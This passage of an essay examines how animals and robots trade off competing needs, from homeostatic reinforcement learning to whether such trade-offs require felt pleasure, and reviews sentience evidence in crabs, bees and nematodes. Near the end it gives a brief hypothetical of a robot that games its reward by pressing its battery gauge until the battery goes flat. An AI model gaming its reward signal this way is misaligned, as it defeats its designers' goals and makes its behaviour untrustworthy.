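Researchers have since combined this definition of reward with deep learning, which uses large neural networks and can handle much richer surroundings. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal states. The agents got no reward for movement itself, but they had to move to reach food and reduce a deficit.

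These agents can also accept a larger deviation now for a smaller total later. Fever is an example in animals, since a raised temperature is a deviation that helps the body fight infection. The 1976 rule would reject this trade-off because the first step increases the cost. A learning agent can discover that the trade-off is worthwhile if it survives enough trials, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than with a robot that breaks when it fails.

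Having several needs makes exploration harder too. An agent that has just found water should stay to drink, but it also has to find out where the food is, and the value of that knowledge changes with its hunger. Yoshida and colleagues think existing methods would need to be modified to handle this. They also suggest giving an agent a model of its own body but not of the world, reasoning that people can predict when they will be hungry without knowing where they will find a meal. Such an agent would have part of the foresight that Wawerla and Vaughan found lacking in cue × deficit, without needing a map. Yoshida and colleagues still describe real robots as a potential application of the framework.

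In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), each agent is rewarded for reducing its own deviation from its set points, and in one condition it can also sense its partner's internal state. A deficit can make it harder for an agent to look after itself, which was usually not the case in earlier models. McFarland's cost function would have to rise more steeply for such an agent, because each unit of deficit also reduces its ability to remove the rest.

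The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) applies the idea to machines with a job to do. Its internal variables include available energy, motor strain, heat and the machine's uncertainty about its own state. When these variables deviate from their preferred ranges, the framework turns the deviations into a cost and subtracts it from the reward for the task. This is meant to keep success at the task from making up for a severe internal problem.

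Subtraction alone does not guarantee that. If overheating has a cost of 60 and finishing the job earns 100, the machine still gains 40 by overheating. The designer would have to make the cost rise without limit near the lethal boundary, or forbid some states altogether. The *Interoceptive machine framework* also lets the internal variables influence the choice of action directly, and a designer could use this to set such a limit. The limit would then rule out what Wawerla and Vaughan recommended for an urgent rescue, which was to let the robot's battery run flat.

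## Whether optimal trade-offs need a felt currency, 2008–2026

The robots described so far chose between needs by comparing deficits, cues and learned values, and their builders did not need to assume that the machines felt anything. McFarland addressed the question of feeling in *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), a book about whether animals and robots might have minds very different from ours.

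### McFarland on robot and animal minds

Much of the book follows an imaginary robot that works as a night watchman. It has to recognise intruders, call for help and ration its energy so that it can work again the next night. McFarland gradually gives it more abilities and compares it with animals. According to a review in Times Higher Education, *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), he uses costs and benefits to explain how a successful robot or animal keeps doing the right thing. He does not think that doing the right thing is enough to show that either has a mind.

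McFarland described two ways an animal might settle a conflict between its needs. In the hedonic model, feelings of pleasure and displeasure from different parts of the body combine, and the animal adjusts its behaviour to maximise pleasure. In the automaton model, the adjustments are automatic, and the system is tuned to produce the best compromise. For McFarland, the main difference was that the hedonic animal explicitly represents the quantity it maximises, while in the automaton it is only implicit.

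This contrast conflates whether a system represents value with whether it feels anything. A cue × deficit robot compares explicit scores, so it is not an automaton in McFarland's sense. Those scores serve as a proximal currency, but nothing in the robot's program refers to pleasure, and there is no obvious sign that the currency is felt.

McFarland also discussed Cabanac's experiments in which people endured discomfort for money. People can say why they made a choice, which seems to favour the hedonic model. But McFarland noted that an unconscious process can apparently replace a conscious motive, so he doubted that even trade-offs involving money must be partly conscious.

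McFarland's standard for subjective experience required an agent to have the experience and also know that it was having it. By this standard, a sleeper who turns over to relieve a sore shoulder does not demonstrate pain, and neither does a struggling fish. He thought there was not enough evidence to decide whether fish feel anything, or even whether his own dog, Border, did. Anyone who believes that an animal can suffer without knowing it will find the standard too strict.

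Oxford University Press published an extract from the book about a robot sheepdog. The robot's first priority is to keep the flock together, and the shepherd can only tell it to go faster or slower. When a sheep goes lame, the shepherd wants to leave it behind. He twice tells the robot to speed up, but it keeps to the lame sheep's pace. Then it suddenly races ahead and rounds up the others. Its designer explains that this is a more intelligent model. An observer could easily conclude that the robot understood what the shepherd wanted.

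A simple trade-off could produce the same behaviour even if the robot had no idea why the shepherd gave the order. The program might give an intact flock a value of 10 and an order a value that grows until the robot carries it out. The robot would stay with the lame sheep until the value of the order passed 10, and then speed up.

McFarland's example was cooperation, which he did not accept as proof of mental ability. One alternative explanation is stigmergy. Man Without Qualities quotes McFarland's definition of it as behaviour that results directly from the effects of earlier behaviour on the surroundings. The Brussels robots affected each other partly in this way, through the energy left at the charger. McFarland also thought that computer scientists could easily build explicit representations into a robot, and that the other aspects of a mind were the difficult part.

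The book ends with the claim, reported by Times Higher Education, that people's reluctance to accept robot minds is an "alienist" prejudice that will fade as they come to see robots as "us" and not "them". The prediction may be right, but people could come to see robots this way whether or not the robots felt anything.

### From trade-offs to pleasure in three steps

McFarland left the question of feeling open, but there is a short argument, based on Cabanac's theory, that would settle it:

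1. An agent with competing needs has to rank them.
2. To rank them, it needs a single scale of value inside it.
3. That scale is pleasure, with displeasure as its negative half.

If all three steps are correct, any agent that trades off its needs well, including a robot that leaves its work to recharge, must have feelings.

The first step is harmless if it means only that an agent must do one thing before another, since an observer can always describe the result as a ranking. The second step puts the ranking inside the agent, but the sea slug whose hormone stops it from eating its own eggs is a counterexample. Spurrett connects such cases with the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

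But the hormone has the same effect no matter how hungry the slug is, so it sets a fixed priority and does not make a trade-off. A defender of the argument could accept the example and say that an internal scale is necessary only when amounts matter.

Some wasps make near-optimal trade-offs without seeming to represent the value of their options. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes species that lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids and must decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. In some of these species, the chance of leaving at any moment depends on how many hosts the wasp has met in that patch. On average, this rule comes close to the best balance between laying eggs now and laying them somewhere better later.

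Brown and Birch reserve the term "motivational trade-off" for cases in which the animal represents its options and balances them as it chooses, so they do not apply it here. Their usage makes the second step almost true by definition, but an observer can no longer tell from behaviour alone whether an animal is making such a trade-off.

### When an internal scale is worth its cost

An internal scale may be useful even if it is not necessary. Spurrett argues in *The Descent of Preferences* that evolution will favour one in animals whose body parts have several possible uses and whose surroundings are hard to read from simple cues, provided that its benefits outweigh its disadvantages and it can evolve from what the animal already has.

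A scale for comparing uses would be useless in a car's airbag, which has only one job, to inflate when a sensor detects a crash. A monkey's arm can pick fruit, hold a branch or fend off a rival, but only one at a time, so the monkey will do better if something in its brain tracks which use is worth most at the moment.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that most animals could manage with a fairly fixed hierarchy of drives. In his view, signals from inside the body are reliable because its parts have a common interest, whereas predators and rivals have reasons to deceive. Spurrett replies that even honest signals can be hard to interpret. An artificial sweetener, for example, activates the same receptors as sugar but provides no energy. Temperature signals are hard to interpret because the ratio of cold receptors to warmth receptors varies across the skin. It is about eight to one on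 a person's nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine many of these signals to tell how much the body needs warmth.

An animal with a fixed hierarchy also wastes opportunities, because it will not give up a little of a higher good for a lot of a lower one. A scale is worth having only if this waste exceeds the energy the scale uses. Suppose the extra brain tissue needed for a scale uses 2 units of energy a day, and the animal loses 10 units with each wrong choice under a fixed hierarchy. If it chooses wrongly one day in ten, it loses an average of 1 unit a day, and the scale is not worth having. If it chooses wrongly three days in ten, it loses an average of 3 units a day, and the scale is worth having.

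This reasoning suggests that animals should have internal scales for some choices but not others. An omnivore with an otherwise simple life might rank its foods in fine detail but switch from feeding to fleeing whenever danger passes a threshold. Hunger could raise that threshold, so that a starving animal took greater risks, even if the animal had no single scale for food, safety and everything else it does.

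When an animal does compare very different activities, Spurrett thinks it has to use an abstract scale. Calories would not work, because energy is not always the animal's scarcest resource. He borrows an example from McFarland and Bösser's book, in which shoppers who are not poor are more likely to run short of time than of money. A shopper who counted only money would waste time crossing town to save a few pence.

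There is good evidence that some brains have a scale of this kind. The earlier recordings from neurons that direct a monkey's eyes involved only juice or water rewards, but a later study found that such neurons also reflected the value of social rewards. In people, activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rises with the value of many kinds of monetary reward, and other studies have found similar signals for food, pain and reputation. These findings are correlations, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain reduces value to a single number.

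None of this requires the scale to be felt. Spurrett locates these representations of value in brain mechanisms, and says that they are not typically conscious and need not enter into anyone's reasoning. His explanation of why they evolved requires only that they make choices more efficient, which an unfelt scale would do equally well.

### Whether the scale has to be felt

The cue × deficit robot has a single scale, so it is not an objection to the second step of the argument. If the robot feels nothing, it is a counterexample to the third step, because its scale is not pleasure. The rule requires only that the robot can compare the scores and that they change with its deficits and surroundings.

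A defender of felt currency can object that "if the robot feels nothing" assumes the point in dispute. Some philosophers identify mental states by what they do. If pleasure is whatever scale an agent uses to weigh its needs, then the robot has a simple form of pleasure, and calling it unfeeling is the prejudice that McFarland complained about. The robot could have feelings even though engineers can explain everything it does without mentioning them, because a complete account of the cells in a human brain might not mention the pain that people feel either.

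This is a good objection to treating the robot as proof, but it does not establish the argument's conclusion that an agent that makes trade-offs has feelings. If "pleasure" just means the scale that an agent uses, the third step is true by definition, and a chess program enjoys a strong position in the same sense. The definition also gives no reason to think that the robot or the program has subjective experience, which is what people want to know when they ask whether a machine feels. Answering that question would require evidence besides the trade-off itself.

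There is another difficulty if pleasure is one scale among several. Spurrett points out that an agent with two complete scales for choosing its actions would have more causes than its behaviour needs, so he thinks at most one of the current theories of a proximal currency can be right. The pleasure theory is not obviously the right one, since people endure a great deal of pain to climb mountains. Cabanac could answer that the satisfaction of the climb outweighs the pain, but only separate ratings of each could test that.

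A defender could also make a weaker claim. Perhaps simple trade-offs can be made without feeling, but open-ended ones cannot. Or perhaps neither kind requires feeling, and it is just how people and other animals happen to make them. The robot is much less relevant to these two claims.

### Open-ended choices

In *Consciousness matters*, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022) propose that experience is a "mental currency" with which an agent can compare very different things. One of their examples is the choice between going for a walk with friends and staying at home to read. The options differ in setting and company, and neither meets an obvious bodily need, yet people compare them easily. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's explanation is that every experience has some value to the person who has it, which puts all of that person's experiences in one space.

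They use two wines to argue that bodily needs alone cannot explain preferences. The wines contain the same number of calories, but a drinker likes one and dislikes the other. The drinker's energy deficit cannot explain the difference. On their view, the taste has a value of its own, which exists only because someone experiences it.

The designers of the robots in the earlier sections drew up the list of needs in advance, even for the agents that learned. People keep adding new items to theirs, such as new dishes, jokes and kinds of music. According to Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, a reward set by a programmer or by evolution has no value for the system, which pursues the reward only because of how it is built. So we may learn little about how an agent could choose among an unlimited variety of things from a robot that balances two fixed needs perfectly.

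This is the best reply to the argument from the robot, and it identifies a limit of the cost-function theory, which has to start with a set of axes. But valuing new things may not require feeling. A designer can reward an agent for keeping as many future options open as possible, a measure Klyubin and colleagues called "empowerment". Such an agent can assign a value to situations its designer never imagined. The designer still chose the measure, but people don't choose all their values either, such as finding sweetness pleasant. McFarland similarly argued that a robot that could be held accountable for its actions would need its own values and could revise them by learning, but that the learning would depend on some values it had from the start.

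Large language models are a harder case. A model can give a sensible answer when asked to choose between the walk and the book, even though no programmer entered a value for either. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) think such models probably do not have experiences. If they are right, an unfeeling system can at least rank options that have little in common. However, the model learned from the writings of people who had enjoyed walking and reading, so it may only be repeating values that began as feelings. It is also unclear whether the answer expresses any preference of the model's own.

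Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry cite a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert as further support. Someone offers you a large reward if you agree to lose all experience while continuing to behave exactly as before. Most people would refuse, except perhaps to save a loved one or cure cancer. Their refusal shows how much they value experience, but it doesn't show that experience has a function, because an unfeeling duplicate that behaved exactly like them would also refuse.

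The case of a patient known as TN is more relevant to behaviour. Damage to the visual areas on both sides of his brain had left him blind, yet he could walk down a corridor and avoid obstacles. He still needed a guide in everyday life, even after people had told him what he could do. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry infer that he was unwilling to find his own way because he lacked visual experience. He may also have had good reason to distrust an ability that he could not notice himself using and that might have failed him in traffic. The case also concerns the experience of seeing rather than pleasure or displeasure.

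Moncoucy and colleagues, who include Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, concede that an unconscious system could in principle signal value just as well as feelings do, but they reply that feelings have become goals as well as signals. One example is the taste for sugar, which people now indulge even when it harms them. They compare this with Goodhart's law in economics, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They think we cannot fully explain such behaviour without mentioning what the experience is like.

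A machine can also pursue a signal instead of the thing it stands for. If a robot's reward depended on the reading of its battery gauge, and it learned that pressing on the gauge raised the reading, it might keep pressing until the battery went flat. An engineer could explain this without mentioning feeling. People probably eat sweets because of how they taste, but the evidence for this has to come from what they report and what is known about their brains, since pursuing a signal does not by itself show that anything is felt.

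### How animals happen to do it

Even if trade-offs do not require feeling, evolution may have used feeling to make them, just as birds fly with feathered wings although aircraft fly without feathers. Moncoucy and colleagues defend a claim of this kind. They allow that the same abilities could exist without experience, but think this would have required a different evolutionary history.

Some of the evidence comes from people with pain asymbolia, who can say where an injury is but do not mind it, and do not protect themselves even when the damage could be permanent. Detecting an injury is therefore not enough to make a person avoid it. Something must also mark the injury as bad, and in most people this comes with an unpleasant feeling. But the patients have lost both the feeling and the urge to protect themselves, so their brain damage may have removed a process that normally causes both,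 in which case the feeling need not cause the urge.

Moncoucy and colleagues also cite experiments by Skora and others on learning which actions bring a reward. They take these to show that people need conscious awareness for this kind of learning, even when they only have to recognise a shape. These experiments are a more direct test of whether consciousness does anything, but they concern awareness of the cue that predicts the reward, so they leave open whether the reward's value must also be felt.

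In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book *Explaining Our Actions*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that pleasure and displeasure play a role in nearly all decisions. On his account, when a person imagines doing something, brain networks respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. Desiring the outcome, or being repelled by it, consists in this response becoming part of how the person represents it. The person can then compare a holiday with a new bicycle by comparing the responses to each.

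On this theory, pleasure comes before desire. Carruthers treats pleasure as a representation of how good something is for the organism, which can be wrong, as it is when junk food tastes wonderful. Many philosophers instead define a pleasure as an experience that someone wants to have or to continue, which makes it trivial that people choose what pleases them. The theory avoids this circularity. Carruthers also points out that people enjoy finishing a tiresome job without wanting the moment to continue or wanting another such job.

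If Carruthers is right, pleasure is the common scale in nearly all decisions, as Cabanac claimed. But Carruthers also holds that pleasure can be unconscious. His example is the reward signal that parts of the brain below the cortex receive from the gut when it detects sugar or fat. On this view, pleasure is a proximal currency that is only sometimes felt. His theory therefore supports the third step of the argument as worded, but the conclusion that an agent with such a scale must have conscious feelings no longer follows.

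Pain casts doubt on whether feelings make a good currency. A currency is supposed to help its user compare options, but severe pain makes it hard to think about anything else. Brown and Birch describe experiments in which pain made people worse at simple tasks, such as telling a high tone from a low one. People in pain also take more risks and give more weight to immediate rewards. Someone with a medical problem may weigh up an operation more sensibly after seeing a scan than while in pain.

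Intense pain may still be useful in an emergency, when a fast decision matters more than a careful one. Brown and Birch suggest that animals may have an older way of deciding, in which feelings push them directly from one activity to another. An animal feeding in the cold might leave its food when the cold became severe enough to take over its attention. This would be a trade-off, because a better meal could hold its attention for longer, but the animal would not have compared how the cold and the meal felt.

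### What a trade-off is evidence of

Many researchers treat motivational trade-offs as one of several signs that an animal is sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. Robert Elwood and his colleagues gave small electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells. Higher voltages made the crabs more likely to leave, but it took a higher voltage to drive them from a better shell, or from any shell when they could smell a predator. For a day after a shock, they were also readier to move into a new shell.

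Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees a choice between cool feeders and uncomfortably hot ones. When the liquid was equally sweet in both, nearly all the bees chose the cool feeders. When the hot feeders held much sweeter liquid, most bees chose them despite the heat. The bees chose before they landed, so they must have relied on what they had learned. In a follow-up experiment, ten bees made the same pattern of choices when the feeders were empty, though that is a very small sample.

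These results count against the view that insects and crabs only have reflexes. It is less clear whether they are evidence of feeling, because the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons, makes similar trade-offs. It is more likely to cross a barrier of copper or concentrated sugar to reach a smell that usually means food when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or the worm has gone without food for a few hours.

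In some of these trade-offs, two of the worm's sensory neurons send signals to a third, which in effect adds up the signals for going forward and for turning back. In a well-fed worm, to use invented numbers, the smell might contribute 5 for going forward and the barrier 6 for turning back, so the worm turns back. Hunger weakens a loop that normally strengthens the barrier's signal, and if this reduces the 6 to 4, the worm goes forward. The worm responds to the chemicals that reach it, and hunger changes how strongly it responds, but it does not seem to represent the food or its own condition.

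Some critics conclude that trade-offs are no evidence of sentience. Brown and Birch disagree, partly because nobody can be certain that the worm feels nothing. They mainly argue that the evidence depends on how the animal makes the trade-off. They list seven possible mechanisms, four of which involve sentience.

| Mechanism | How it produces a trade-off | Part played by feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The animal considers its feelings along with other information | Enters into the reasoning |
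| Automatic affective competition | The animal has several feelings at once, and their relative strength determines what it does | Serves as the common currency |
| Attention capture | Options compete before they become conscious, and the animal feels only the winner | Drives the action after the competition |
| Affectively learned habits | Past pleasure and displeasure have shaped what the animal does | Needed during learning only |
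| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states suppress one another | None |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has shaped what the animal does | None |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution has shaped a fixed response to certain cues | None |

Only automatic affective competition is clearly Cabanac's theory. With attention capture, the animal has feelings, but it feels the winning motivation only after the comparison is over. With affectively learned habits, it may feel nothing when it chooses, much as Dickinson and Balleine's rats could act on a value they had learned earlier. So even proof that an animal was sentient and made good trade-offs would not show that it used a felt currency.

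Experiments might distinguish some of these mechanisms. If current pain captures a bee's attention more than remembered pain, the bee should need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose one from a distance. A single scale that ignored attention would give the same exchange rate in both cases. The prediction is not certain, because people sometimes accept a larger pain now to avoid dreading a smaller one later.

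Brown and Birch think a trade-off is better evidence of sentience if the animal combines good and bad with a representation of the world, draws on several senses or on memory, and shows effects on attention. They also look for fast, centralised decisions that take over from other ways of choosing as a stimulus intensifies. The trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and those in nematodes have none. Brown and Birch regard the evidence from the first group as real but far from conclusive.

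Their list is reasonable, but it depends on a link between trade-offs and feeling that nobody has tested properly. Researchers can study unconscious perception by showing people pictures too briefly for them to notice, but Brown and Birch know of no comparable study of trade-offs. If people could make trade-offs equally well without consciousness, even sophisticated ones would be poor evidence of feeling. It is also unknown whether species that make trade-offs tend to have the other proposed signs of sentience.

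By these criteria, the cue × deficit robot belongs with the nematode. It reacts to what its sensors detect at that moment, and its deficits change how strongly it reacts. An engineer could give the robot more of the listed features by adding a map, a memory and something that worked like attention. These would be weaker evidence than the same features in a crab, because the engineer could have added them to pass the test, and because a crab's nervous system shares a common ancestry with ours.

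Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues also considered competing goals in their list of 14 indicators of consciousness for AI systems, which they published in 2023 and updated in 2025. They drew the indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and assumed, for the sake of argument, that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. A system meets the agency indicator if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs to pursue goals, especially if it responds flexibly when goals compete. McFarland and Spier's robot balanced competing goals but did not learn, so it would not meet this indicator. Cos and colleagues' simulated agent did learn, and probably would. Butlin and colleagues do not treat any single indicator as sufficient for consciousness. Their indicators also concern consciousness in general, so meeting this one need not be a reason to think a system feels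 pleasure or pain.
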